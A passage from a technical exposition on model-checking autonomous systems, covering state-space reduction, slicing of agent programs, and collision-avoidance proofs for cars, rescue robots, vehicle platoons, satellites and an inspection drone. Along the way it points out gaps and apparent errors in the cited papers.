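- If s is a crash, h(s) must count as a crash.

Suppose the car crashes in some run of the full model before the detector has made any error. The first condition ensures that the corresponding run of the reduced model also contains no error up to that point, and the second ensures that it contains the crash. The reduced run therefore violates the guarantee, and the model checker will find this violation or another one. Since every violation in the full model produces one in the reduced model, proving the guarantee for the reduced model also proves it for the full model.

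Demanding more of the detector in the reduced model breaks the first condition, even though it might seem cautious. Suppose a car with worse brakes needs one more cell to stop. A correct detector first outputs "seen" at distance 2, and the car rolls through distance 1 and hits the obstacle. Now suppose the engineer adds a safety margin to the reduced model by counting the detector as correct only if it already outputs "seen" at distance 3. In that model, a car whose detector meets this stricter requirement stops at distance 1, so the guarantee holds. The real crash still appears in the reduced model, but only after an output that counts as an error, so it doesn't violate the formula.

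If the engineer merges distances 1 and 0 and labels the merged state "no crash", the second condition fails and the reduced model hides every collision. Labelling it "crash" is sound, but the original car then appears to crash when it stops safely at distance 1. If the engineer merges distances 3 and 2, the first condition forces the reduced model to count "not seen" as right at both distances, although it is a miss at 2. The model checker then returns a false counterexample in which the car misses the obstacle at distance 2.

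Over-approximation preserves statements about all runs, but not statements that some run exists. This affects the vacuity test from the previous section, which looks for a run where perception is correct and the danger occurs. A run found in the reduced model may not exist in the full model, so the engineer has to replay it there. The same applies to the check that perception can always stay correct.

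An under-approximation permits only some of the system's runs. Its counterexamples are therefore real, but its proofs cover only the runs that remain. Deleting every state in which the detector is wrong, as in the previous section, produces an under-approximation of the braking car. A proof on this model fully establishes the weak-until form of the claim, but only partially establishes that the car never crashes.

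| Kind of check | If no violation appears | If a violation appears |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reduction (symbolic search, partial-order reduction, symmetry reduction) | The formula holds in the full model | The full model violates the formula |
| Over-approximation | The formula holds in the full model | The violation may be false and needs replaying |
| Under-approximation, including a bounded search | The formula holds on the runs covered | The full model violates the formula |
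| Components checked separately | The whole system satisfies the formula if every component passes | The whole system may still satisfy the formula |

If a reduced model adds some runs and removes others, neither a safety proof nor a violation found in it necessarily carries over to the full model. Realistic models often do both, for example by simplifying a vehicle's motion and limiting what other vehicles may do.

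### Slicing the program of a Mars rover

Slicing removes the parts of a program that cannot affect the property being checked. Bordini and colleagues classify it as a precise form of under-approximation, because the slice keeps all the behaviour relevant to the property. Checking the slice should therefore give the same result as checking the full program.

*State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2004) measured the reduction on a simplified Mars rover. The rover's program has 25 plans in AgentSpeak, a language in which changes in the agent's beliefs or goals trigger plans. The scenario draws on a failure of NASA's Sojourner rover, which positioned itself badly before placing its spectrometer arm on a rock, and so collected no useful data.

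The slicing algorithm first builds a graph of dependencies. These lead from a plan's trigger to the actions in the plan, from an action to the changes it makes in the environment, and from those changes to the plans they trigger. The algorithm keeps a plan only if a path leads from its trigger to something the property mentions. The researchers then used the model checker SPIN to verify two properties before and after slicing:

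| Property | Plans removed | Time saved | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the rover places its arm on a rock, it believes it is correctly positioned | The four plans for sending data to Earth | 25.6% | 33% |
| Whenever the rover intends to send its remaining data, it eventually holds no data that it does not believe it has sent | One plan for approaching ordinary rocks | About 26% | 21% |

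The second property shows that removing a single plan can matter. The rover may notice a new rock at any moment while sending data, and each time it starts a second task that can interleave with the first in many ways. SPIN's own slicing algorithm did not reduce the state space. Bordini and colleagues explain that such general-purpose slicers cannot use the meaning of beliefs and intentions to decide what is irrelevant.

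Reductions of this size are useful, but they don't overcome the explosion. Adding one independent yes-or-no belief to the rover can double the number of states, which outweighs the reduction from slicing. The gains also vary with the program and the property. Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher (2019), in *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification*, cite a 61% reduction in run time for one property in a 2009 article by the same team. When they applied that team's method to a satellite program with 35 plans, it removed 11 plans but did not speed up verification.

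Their own method can also remove individual steps within a plan. It cut the satellite program from 117,554 states to 67,670, and the time from about 38 minutes to about 27 minutes. On a small cruise-control program, both methods reduced the time from 12.4 seconds to just over 5 seconds.

The cruise-control program also shows how slicing can change an agent's behaviour. It is written in Gwendolen, another language for agents with beliefs and goals. If a Gwendolen agent has a goal but finds no applicable plan, it enters a tight loop and stops checking what it perceives. A plan that does nothing can therefore be essential because it keeps the agent out of this loop. The older method removes such plans, so the model checker may examine an agent that stops perceiving when the original would not. The newer method keeps them, but Winikoff and colleagues leave its formal proof of correctness to future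 work. Bordini and colleagues only outlined a proof for the older method.

### Replacing a vehicle's motion with a simpler one

Differential equations describe the curved path of a real vehicle, and no algorithm, however much memory it has, can decide in general whether a system that combines such equations with discrete decisions is safe. In *Model Checking Collision Avoidance of Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicles*, Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues therefore replace the motion with a simpler version in two steps.

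The first step uses the reference path, which consists of straight segments between the points chosen by the vehicle's route planner. The real vehicle deviates from this path, but Fan and colleagues showed in earlier work that the deviation is at most some distance L if the tracking error has a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that limits the error. If every point of the reference path is more than L from every obstacle, the real vehicle can't hit any of them.

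The second step examines positions only at time intervals of length ε. An obstacle might cross the vehicle's path between two samples, so Gu and colleagues require ε ≤ L/V, where V is the obstacle's maximum speed and L now includes the tracking errors of both the vehicle and the obstacle. The obstacle then moves at most L between consecutive samples, so it can't cross a segment of the path if it is more than L away from the segment at both samples.

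An obstacle can come within L between samples without crossing the path, by passing the end of a segment or the outside of a corner. For example, it could be just over L away at both samples but only about 0.87 L away halfway between them. The proof does not cover these cases because it assumes that the obstacle must cross the path. Requiring a distance of 1.12 L at each sample would rule them out.

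Apart from this gap, if the sampled model has no collisions, neither does the real motion. The converse does not hold because, as Gu and colleagues point out, a vehicle can pass an obstacle safely even though its reference path comes within L of it. *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicle Models*, a longer version of the work by Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues, also uses the error bound to choose the map's cell size, since cells that are too large block usable paths and ones that are too small waste computation.

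The model over-approximates the motion but leaves out some of what could happen in the environment. It assumes that obstacles keep the same direction and acceleration for several samples at a time, and that they never first appear too close to avoid. The second assumption is also about perception, since the vehicle must detect every obstacle in time to react. The proof therefore doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the sensors detect too late.

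Gu and colleagues used the model checker Uppaal Stratego to test a collision-avoidance algorithm that steers the vehicle by simulated forces of attraction and repulsion. The algorithm initially failed in every scenario. In some runs, the forces pulled the vehicle towards the obstacle. In others, the vehicle met an obstacle head-on and repeatedly backed away and returned until it reached the edge of the map, where the obstacle hit it. The researchers corrected both faults and repeated the tests:

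| Scenario | States checked for collisions | Collision-free? | States checked for arrival | Always arrives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle, one speed, travel time 25 | 547,617 | Yes | 545,505 | Yes |
| One obstacle, one speed, travel time 85, in three phases | 3,222,290 | Yes | 3,217,767 | Yes |
| One obstacle, three speeds, travel time 15 | 12,317,809 | Yes | 12,498,924 | Yes |
| Two obstacles, one speed, travel time 15 | 1,398,011 | No | 226,896,902 | Yes |

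The last column of state counts shows that proving the vehicle arrives took over 400 times as many states with two obstacles as with one, even though the journey was shorter. The two-obstacle proof took 43 minutes on a server with 256 GB of memory. Finding the collision in the two-obstacle case took under 8 seconds, because the search could stop at the first violation. The model counts any approach within the error bounds as a collision, so this violation might be only a near miss for the real vehicle.

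The researchers also propose dividing a long journey into phases and checking each separately. This is valid if each phase starts from the states in which the previous one can end. In their experiment, the largest phase needed about 1.5 million states, less than half the total for the journey. But that total is exactly the sum of the three phases, and the researchers report no run of the undivided journey, so the results don't show how much the division saved.

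### One car, two models

*Formally Modeling Autonomous Vehicles in LNT for Simulation and Testing* (Marsso, Mateescu and colleagues, 2022) presents two models of an autonomous car, one for control and one for perception. Both are written in LNT, a modelling language for systems whose components run concurrently, and each includes only the detail its purpose requires.

The control model includes a GPS, a radar, a route planner and a component that moves the car. Its map is a graph of 22 streets and 8 crossroads, and a car or obstacle always occupies a whole street. The perception model replaces this map with a ten-by-ten grid. Obstacles have sizes and speeds, and a simulated LiDAR (a laser scanner) scans only the five-by-five block of cells around the car. It marks cells behind a building or another car as unknown. This model omits the route planner and gives the car a list of moves to follow.

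| Model, with two obstacles | States | Transitions | States after merging equivalent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59,781 | 179,884 | 13,305 |
| Perception | 27,168 | 50,719 | 14,595 |

Both models took about a minute or less to generate on a laptop. Marsso and colleagues never built a combined model, so there is no measurement of how much the separation saved. Multiplying the two sizes gives about 1.6 billion states, but this is a poor estimate of the combined model's size because both models contain the same kinds of obstacles and events. The last column shows the effect of merging states with exactly equivalent future behaviour, which removed 78% of the control model's states and 46% of the perception model's. The merging happened after the software had generated the full models, so it could not have helped if they had been too large to generate.

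The perception model includes two further reductions. A scheduler makes the obstacles and the car move in a fixed order within each time step, which removes equivalent orderings much as partial-order reduction does. Another component restricts random movements so that distant obstacles can only approach the car. This makes the scenarios more relevant for testing but removes some runs, so finding no collision would be only a partial result.

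The researchers built the models mainly to generate test scenarios, and they describe properties for checking that the models behave sensibly. One is that the car's recorded position is consistent with its last move. Another is that every run ends with the car arriving, a collision, or the obstacles completing their moves. Neither property rules out a collision. Both are written in a branching-time logic, although LTL could express them too.

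Separating the models also limits what they can show about perception. In the control model, the radar receives the true positions of the obstacles, so the planner never has to handle a missed obstacle. In the perception model, the LiDAR can fail to detect a hidden pedestrian, but no route planner reacts to what it does detect. Neither model can therefore show whether a perception failure would cause the car to make decisions that lead to an accident. Marsso and colleagues plan to unify the two models.

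## A rescue robot and a cruise-control agent: from what the agent believes to what is true

Engineers can verify the decision program for every input it could receive, correct or incorrect, and separately state what must be true of those inputs for the outcome to be good. This is an alternative to building separate models of perception and control.

An ordinary safety proof establishes G ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) replaces this with G B ¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes (B) that nothing bad is happening. In practice, the paper's safety properties mostly connect actions with beliefs, for example that a car accelerates only if it believes the gap ahead is safe. The aim is to show that the agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe.

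Dennis and colleagues paraphrase their formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but that is G ¬B bad, which is weaker than their formula because the negation is outside the belief operator. An agent with no information at all would satisfy the paraphrase.

### Beliefs, plans and the model checker AJPF

The method needs a decision program whose beliefs a model checker can inspect. Dennis and colleagues use belief-desire-intention agents. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. All three are data structures. A belief is an entry such as *safe* in the program's memory, often put there by the software that processes sensor readings.

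They write the agents in Gwendolen, the language of the cruise-control program in the slicing experiments. A Gwendolen program consists mainly of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of things to do. One of the cruise-control agent's plans has the goal of driving at the speed limit as its trigger and the belief that the car can accelerate as its condition. If the agent has both, it accelerates and then waits before checking its speed.

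AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is the model checker for these programs. Most model checkers need someone to write a model of the program first, and that translation can introduce errors. AJPF avoids this by running the program itself, on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and try a different continuation. If the environment model makes a random choice, such as whether a sensor reports a person, AJPF explores every outcome. However, *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) reports that AJPF is at least an order of magnitude slower than Java PathFinder, the already slow system it is built on.

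AJPF formulas are LTL formulas with extra operators for the agent's state. Besides B, this section uses A and I. A *x* means that *x* is the last action the agent took, and I *x* means that the agent has the goal *x* and has selected a plan to achieve it.

### The rescue robot

The robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried in rubble. Its sensor detects the person only from the same square. The program picks a square it hasn't checked, sends the robot there, and records the square as empty if the sensor detects nobody. It continues until the sensor detects the person or it has recorded every square as empty.

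Each time the program asks for sensor input, the environment model answers "human" or "no human" at random. There is no need to model where the person is, so the sensor may report someone in an empty square or miss someone who is there. With this environment model, AJPF confirmed several properties, including these two:

1. G(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))
2. (G ¬B human) → (F B at(0,0) ∧ F B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ F B at(2,2))

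Under Property 1, a safety property, the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty. Under Property 2, if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in each of the nine squares.

Dennis and colleagues print property 2 with two different scopes for "always". Their general formula and their description in words agree with the version above, where G applies only to ¬B human. When they write the formula out for nine squares, they put G around the whole implication:

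G(¬B human → (F B at(0,0) ∧ … ∧ F B at(2,2)))

This requires the robot to visit all nine squares after any moment when it doesn't believe it sees a person. The robot violates this if it detects the person in the second square, because it had no such belief in the first square, yet it stops without visiting the other seven. The wider scope is therefore probably a misprint, even though the paper gives it as the version that was checked.

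#### From the robot's beliefs to the person in the rubble

Neither property says anything about where the person actually is. To connect the beliefs to the facts, Dennis and colleagues define two conditions:

- *correct_sensors*: the robot believes it sees a person if and only if they are in the same square.
- *correct_movement*: for every square, the robot believes it is there if and only if it is there.

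They also define *found_human* to mean that the robot and the person are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the person. The theorem is

(G correct_sensors ∧ G correct_movement ∧ the person stays in one square forever) → F found_human.

The proof considers two cases. Let *h* be the person's square.

- Suppose the robot believes at some moment that it sees a person. Its sensors are correct, so the two are in the same square, and *found_human* is true.
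- Suppose the robot never believes this. By property 2, it eventually believes it is in *h*, and because its movement is correct, it really is there. The person is there too, so correct sensors make the robot believe it sees a person. This contradicts the supposition, so the second case can't occur.

Model checking establishes only property 2, which is a fact about the program. The rest is deduction, which a person can do by hand. Dennis and colleagues also used a theorem prover, the Logics Workbench, to prove the theorem automatically for the 3 × 3 grid.

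The proof fails if the person can move, because the person might not be in *h* when the robot arrives. Suppose the robot finds (0,0) empty and goes to (1,1), and the person then crawls from (0,1) to (0,0). The robot doesn't recheck squares, so it searches the remaining seven, concludes that the area is empty and leaves. Every sensor reading on this run was correct, but the belief *area_empty* is false because it relies on remembered readings that have gone out of date, and *correct_sensors* covers only the current reading.

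The rescue robot's guarantee is a liveness property, unlike the braking car's weak-until guarantee, so a robot that takes a year to find the person still satisfies it. Requiring the robot to find the person within nine visited squares would turn the conclusion, F found_human, into a safety property. The program should meet that limit because it never checks a square twice.

The movement assumption is also stronger than it looks. The program adds the belief that the robot is in the new square before issuing the command to move. If these count as separate steps, the belief is briefly false on every move, so G correct_movement is false and the theorem is vacuously true. To avoid this, the assumption must apply only to states where the robot has finished moving.

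#### A second robot

In a larger version, the searching robot calls a second robot to lift the rubble. Dennis and colleagues checked the two programs separately, which keeps each verification search small. They showed that if the searcher believes it has found the person, it eventually sends a message, and that if the lifter receives the message, it eventually believes the person is free. Combining these results requires assuming that every message the searcher sends reaches the lifter.

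This simple lifter concludes that the person is free because it has moved some rubble. A more careful one keeps lifting until its sensors report that the person is clear. AJPF can't confirm that this lifter ever believes the person is free, because on some runs the sensors never report it. It did confirm a property about the lifter's intentions:

B human(X,Y) → F(I free(human) ∨ B free(human))

If the lifter believes a person is at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free. Proving that it always comes to believe they are free requires also assuming that, whenever it intends to free someone, its sensors eventually report the rubble clear. This result still concerns only the lifter's belief, so proving that the person is actually free requires another assumption about perception.

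### The cruise-control agent

For the rescue robot, a few lines of logic were enough to get from beliefs to facts. A car needs a separate proof about motion, because whether "the gap is safe" implies "there is no collision" depends on speed and braking.

The cruise-control agent tries to drive at the speed limit. It accelerates if it believes the gap to the car in front is safe and the driver isn't using either pedal. If the gap stops being safe, it brakes. The program receives four yes-or-no inputs: whether the gap is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating and whether the driver is braking. AJPF explored all their combinations, including those where the driver accelerates and brakes at once, and confirmed

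G(A accelerate → B safe).

A more complex agent changes lanes according to the UK Highway Code, keeping left except to overtake. It has seven such inputs, and AJPF confirmed that the agent moves left or right only if it believes that move is safe.

#### How large a gap is safe

A calculation outside the agent determines whether the gap is safe. The formula comes from a proof about car control in *Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011). The following car has speed v, the leading car has speed w, and the gap is d. Cars can accelerate at up to a, and in an emergency they brake at a rate between b (the weakest) and c (the strongest). The follower gets new information and reacts within ε seconds.

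A car braking at a constant rate r from speed v travels v²/(2r) before it stops. In the worst case, the leader brakes at c and the follower only at b. If both start braking now, they don't collide as long as

v²/(2b) < d + w²/(2c).

It is enough to compare where the cars stop. The leader brakes at least as hard as the follower, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped.

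However, the follower might not react for ε seconds, and it might be accelerating at a during that time. It then covers εv + aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aε, from which it needs another (v + aε)²/(2b) to stop. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the condition under which the follower may choose any acceleration:

v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(aε²/2 + εv) < d + w²/(2c)

For example, suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s², c = 8 m/s² and ε = 0.5 seconds.

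| Part of the calculation | Metres |
|---|---|
| Follower's braking distance, v²/(2b) | 90.00 |
| Allowance for the reaction time, (a/b + 1)(aε²/2 + εv) | + 21.35 |
| Leader's braking distance, w²/(2c) | − 56.25 |
| The gap must be larger than | 55.10 |

The formula in the preprint by Dennis and colleagues leaves out the term εv, the distance the follower covers at its current speed before it reacts. The original formula includes this term, and the derivation shows that it belongs there. Without it, the required gap in the example falls to 34.1 metres, so a follower 40 metres behind would count as safe and could accelerate. If the leader braked as hard as possible at that moment, the follower could hit it at about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

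This omission doesn't affect what AJPF proved, because AJPF treats *safe* as an input and never evaluates the formula. For the same reason, AJPF couldn't have detected it.

#### Why obeying the formula prevents a collision

Loos and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that the first inequality is an invariant, meaning that if it holds at the start, it always holds. Their follower can brake at a rate of at least b, choose any acceleration if the second inequality holds, or stay where it is if it has already stopped.

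We can see why this works by comparing where each car would stop if it braked now, the follower at b and the leader at c. The follower's stopping point doesn't move forward while it brakes at b or harder, and the leader's never moves back because the leader can't brake harder than c. When the follower does anything other than brake or stand still, the second inequality already ensures enough room for the next ε seconds.

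Loos and colleagues extended the proof to any number of cars and lanes, with cars entering, leaving and changing lanes. For perception, the proof assumes that every car receives accurate information within ε seconds and identifies the car directly ahead. It also assumes a straight road, accelerations that take effect immediately, and cars of zero length, though adding the car's length to the formula removes the last assumption. Loos and colleagues leave sensor inaccuracy to future work. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) includes the cars' length in its model and likewise allows observations at irregular intervals up to a fixed limit.

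The complete argument for the cruise-control agent has three steps:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The car accelerates only if it believes the gap is safe | AJPF, run on the agent's program |
| It believes the gap is safe only if the formula is true | An assumption about the sensors and the calculation |
| A car that obeys the formula, and otherwise brakes, doesn't collide | KeYmaera, using the equations of motion |

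The first and last claims don't quite match. The proof about motion requires the follower to brake whenever the second inequality fails, but the property AJPF confirmed only restricts acceleration. A car that kept driving at 30 m/s towards a braking leader would satisfy that property and crash. The agent's program has a braking plan, but Dennis and colleagues don't report checking that the agent is braking or has stopped whenever it doesn't believe the gap is safe, which would complete the argument. Losing the belief *safe* triggers the braking plan, so an agent that never had the belief would wait instead of braking.

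### Platoons: separate tools for decisions and timing

The safe gap depends on the reaction time, but AJPF can't check timing. Kamali and colleagues ran into this problem with vehicle platoons, in which automated vehicles closely follow a human-driven lead vehicle.

To join in the middle of a platoon, a vehicle asks the leader for permission. The leader tells the vehicle that the newcomer will join in front of to open a gap of about 17 metres, and then sends its agreement to the newcomer. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane, and automatic speed control closes the distance to the vehicle ahead. Automatic steering takes over once that distance is within 20 metres. The vehicle behind then reduces its gap to about 5 metres.

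Kamali and colleagues used AJPF to check a single vehicle's decision program. The requirement for joining is a weak-until property, which means that a vehicle that wants to join doesn't start changing lane until it believes the leader has agreed, and if it never believes this, it never changes lane. They checked the case where the agreement never comes, which took around 12 hours. They also confirmed that the vehicle doesn't switch to automatic steering if it never believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front.

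They used Uppaal, a model checker for automata with clocks, to check timing. They modelled a leader and three followers, replacing each agent's program with a simpler automaton that sends and receives the same messages. They checked, among other properties, that the gap is already open whenever a vehicle has permission to join, that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds, and that leaving takes 30 to 50 seconds. Checking these properties took less than 3 seconds.

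These times don't match the durations the researchers give for the individual manoeuvres, which add up to 30 to 70 seconds for joining and 20 to 40 for leaving. They would match if changing the spacing took 15 to 25 seconds instead of the stated 5 to 15, so one of the printed figures may be wrong.

A theorem combines the two kinds of result by showing that if every agent passes its checks in an environment without clocks, and the whole platoon passes the timing checks with simplified agents, then the full system satisfies both sets of properties. Removing the clocks over-approximates the environment, because "the message arrives within 3 seconds" becomes "the message eventually arrives", which permits more runs. Simplifying the agents to automata doesn't change the timing if the agents' internal computation takes no time and the automata behave as the programs do. The researchers built the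 automata by hand. To support the claim that they match the programs, the researchers extracted temporal formulas from the automata and checked them on the agent's program.

The theorem applies only if no formula puts a deadline on a belief. A formula can require that a manoeuvre finishes within 5 seconds and that the agent believes it has started, but not that the agent believes something within 5 seconds. The theorem therefore doesn't cover formulas that limit how long the agent's beliefs take to reflect a change in the world. The safe-gap formula needs a limit on this delay as part of ε.

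The size of the agent's program also limited verification. Kamali and colleagues wanted to include procedures for keeping the platoon safe during communication delays, or dissolving it if the delays were too severe. AJPF could not verify any property of the program with these procedures added, so the verified program omits them. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later extended the work to include reasoning about road space. It distinguishes the space a vehicle has claimed from the space it has reserved, which it needs to operate safely. The vehicle turns a claim into a reservation once it decides that changing lane is safe.

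### Does a proof about beliefs say anything about the road?

A belief property can hold on every run even if the car crashes every time. If a fault makes the cruise-control agent believe that the gap is always safe, the agent can accelerate into the car in front without violating G(A accelerate → B safe).

The same is true of the simulated taxi in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017), which was also written in Gwendolen and checked with AJPF. If the taxi can't avoid a collision, it must choose an obstacle that would cause low damage, or moderate damage if no low-damage option exists. The simulated environment gives the agent the expected damage. On a real road, an agent that mistook a concrete post for a cardboard box could steer into the post and still satisfy the property.

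Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, accept that their guarantees cover the agent's decisions, not their effects, but give several reasons for proving them anyway. No model of the real world is precise enough to show for certain what an action will do. They also consider it important that their method distinguishes an agent that causes harm because its beliefs were wrong from one that knew of the danger and went ahead. Finally, they compare the agent to a pilot. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely examines the pilot's choices further. When a program makes those choices, engineers can check them.

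They therefore split the correctness of a system into two questions, whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. They answer only the first.

This is a good defence of the method as one part of a safety argument. A proof that covers every combination of inputs rules out bad decisions as a cause of accidents, at least for the properties checked. It remains valid if someone replaces the sensors with better ones that supply the same kinds of input. The rescue robot's theorem also shows that a belief property can lead to a conclusion about the world once the assumptions are explicit. But for a car that relies on cameras, the accuracy of the beliefs is probably the harder question. Pilots also have to pass eyesight tests, so the comparison with them doesn't make that question less important.

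Dividing the question also makes it easy to overlook assumptions that belong to neither part. Fisher and colleagues translated an aviation rule, that aircraft approaching head-on must turn right, into the formula

G(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right)).

Here, even the proof's conclusion is about what the agent believes. For the aircraft to obey the rule, it must detect the other aircraft and be right about its own direction. An agent can also influence what it perceives, so a proof that it acts well on its beliefs doesn't show that it looks where it should.

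Dennis and colleagues hope to replace the assumption that sensors are always correct with one about how often they are. In their example of such a theorem, if sensors and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, the agent avoids any belief in a bad state 97% of the time. The conclusion would still be about what the agent believes.

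## A satellite and an inspection drone: what failures and assumptions cost the checker

The rescue robot and the cruise-control agent have only a few yes-or-no inputs, and their programs don't handle hardware failures. Dennis and colleagues also checked the program of a satellite whose thrusters can fail. Each possible failure enlarges the environment model, and each assumption about repairs lengthens the formula.

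The satellite flies in formation in low Earth orbit. It is in range of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to handle some faults alone. It has three thrusters, x, y and z, each with two fuel lines. If the first line bursts, the agent can switch to the second. The engineers didn't originally write the agent's program with verification in mind.

### From fuel pressure to a belief

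The satellite's sensors report numbers, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, but the agent's plans refer to facts, such as "thruster x is broken". A separate program, the abstraction engine, translates between them. It adds the belief *broken(x)* when the pressure in the thruster's output line falls below 1, and removes it when the pressure rises above 1. It also calculates how far the satellite is from its assigned position and adds the belief *close_to(middle)* if the distance is small enough.

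To build the environment model, Dennis and colleagues read the abstraction engine's code and listed every belief it can add or remove. AJPF then runs the decision program alone. Each time the agent acts, the environment model supplies or withholds each listed belief at random, and AJPF explores every combination. Two beliefs give 4 combinations per action, and eight give 256.

This model includes combinations that could never occur in orbit but leaves out some real possibilities. Beliefs change only when the agent acts, because the model treats reasoning as instantaneous. To keep the search manageable, Dennis and colleagues restricted the inputs for each check, for example by considering only the middle position in a line of satellites. They print the permitted inputs beside each result, so readers can see which cases it covers.

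AJPF does not check the pressure threshold, so it would have returned the same results if a programmer had typed "below 10" instead of "below 1".

### Assumptions about plans and repairs

The agent's task is to reach the middle position and stay there. It requests a plan from the navigation software, executes it and waits until it believes it has arrived. The goal is F B maintaining, meaning that the agent eventually believes it is maintaining its position. Dennis and colleagues prove this under four assumptions, shown here with shortened names:

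| Assumption | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PlanningSucceeds | G(A request_plan → F B have_plan) | Whenever the agent requests a plan, it eventually believes it has one |
| PlanExecutionSucceeds | G(A execute_plan → F B in_position) | Whenever the agent executes the plan, it eventually believes it is in position |
| ChangingLineSucceeds(x) | G(A change_line(x) → F ¬B broken(x)) | Whenever the agent switches x to its other fuel line, it eventually stops believing that x is broken |
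| NoIrreparableBreaks(x) | G(B broken(x) → G ¬B aborted) | Once the agent believes x is broken, it never believes that it has aborted because of thruster failure |

They checked the agent with no thruster failures, with failures of x only, and with failures of all three thrusters:

| Thrusters that can fail | Assumptions | Conclusion | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The two about plans | F B maintaining | 33 | 10 seconds |
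| x | All four | F B maintaining | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| x, y and z | The two about plans | The agent eventually believes it is maintaining its position, or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The number of states rises about 88-fold from the first row to the second, and about sixfold from the second to the third. These rows don't isolate the effect of the number of failures, because the formulas also differ. The third check has the most inputs, but it has fewer assumptions than the second and a weaker conclusion.

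AJPF processed only three to seven states per second in these checks. Dennis and colleagues report that it is especially slow when the program has to make many logical deductions.

### What the satellite proofs leave open

The conclusion in the third row becomes true as soon as the agent believes a thruster is broken, so it does not constrain how the agent responds to a failure. An agent that switched itself off at that moment would satisfy it.

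Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove the stronger conclusion, F B maintaining, for all three thrusters. This required the two repair assumptions for each thruster, which made eight assumptions instead of four. The automaton for the formula became too large to construct in a reasonable time. Each assumption can double the size of the automaton, so four more can make it 16 times as large. The number of possible inputs per action also rises from 16 to 256, and the two increases multiply.

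So the stronger conclusion covers only failures of x. The agent's plans refer to thrusters through a variable rather than by name, so the result should also apply if only y or only z can fail. It doesn't cover two thrusters failing on the same manoeuvre, where the agent might, for example, finish repairing one while the other is still broken.

The assumption NoIrreparableBreaks also depends on the agent's own program, not just on the thrusters, because *aborted* is a belief that the program adds when it gives up. Suppose the program always gave up at the first fault and never tried the second fuel line. The agent would then abort on every run where x breaks, making the assumption false and the guarantee true, so the formula would hold even though the satellite never repaired anything.

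This is the same weakness as in the car that switches off its own camera. The same kind of test exposes it, because the program that always gives up has no run on which x breaks and all four assumptions hold. A better assumption would involve only things outside the agent's control, such as x breaking at most once.

As with the rescue robot, extending the guarantee from the agent's beliefs to the satellite's actual position requires a further result about the sensors. Dennis and colleagues also doubt anyone could guarantee that plans always succeed.

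### Faults that testing had missed

The engineers had already tested the satellite software in two ways. In simulation, a program they called a "gremlin" introduced hardware failures at chosen points. In a laboratory, they pushed physical model satellites off course by hand.

Model checking still exposed situations that the agent's plans did not cover, all involving information that changes quickly. In one, the agent has already aborted its manoeuvre when it learns that another thruster is broken. In another, it has just repaired a thruster when the thruster reports a fault again. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases.

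The model checker probably found these cases because it tries a failure after every action, whereas a tester has to think of when to introduce one. The search was therefore useful even for an agent whose full guarantee could not be established.

### Several satellites

Dennis and colleagues also checked a leader program that assigns positions to four satellites. Its inputs are messages, so they listed the messages the other satellites can send. They assumed that whenever the leader informs a satellite of its position, the leader eventually believes that the satellite is maintaining that position. Under this assumption, the leader eventually believes that the satellites have formed a line. The check took 18 minutes and covered 1,381 states. Proving that the leader can change the formation from a square to a line took 65 minutes and covered 3,333 states.

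A separate check of a follower supports the leader's assumption. If planning and plan execution succeed, a follower that is taking up its assigned position eventually believes it has reported this to the leader. Combining the two results still requires assuming that messages arrive. To save time, Dennis and colleagues left thruster failures out of these checks, so the checks don't show what happens to the formation when one satellite gives up.

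The formula for one of the leader's safety properties is weaker than its description in words. The description is that the leader never believes it has assigned a satellite to two positions. The formula requires only that if a satellite's position is *left*, it is not both *middle* and *right*. This permits *left* and *middle* together, so the "and" should be an "or".

### A drone that inspects pylons

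The assumptions in the satellite checks apply to beliefs that the abstraction engine has already produced. Dinh and Holvoet's *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions* places its assumptions one stage closer to the sensors. Their drone flies to a series of points around an electricity pylon, and the system has run on a real aircraft.

The drone's perception software outputs numbers, such as altitude and battery level, along with events and status reports. Small programs called monitors turn these into the discrete values that the decision program uses. For example, one monitor compares the battery level with two thresholds and outputs *ok*, *low* or *critical*. Another counts inspection points and moves on to the next when the distance to the current one reaches 0.

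Dinh and Holvoet include the monitors in the model and write their LTL assumptions about the monitors' inputs. A wrong battery threshold could therefore cause a property to fail, unlike the satellite's pressure threshold. Writing altitude′ for the altitude at the next step, some of their assumptions are:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(take_off → altitude′ > altitude) | Taking off always increases the altitude |
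| G((altitude > 0 ∧ altitude′ = 0) → land) | The altitude drops to 0 only when the drone is landing |
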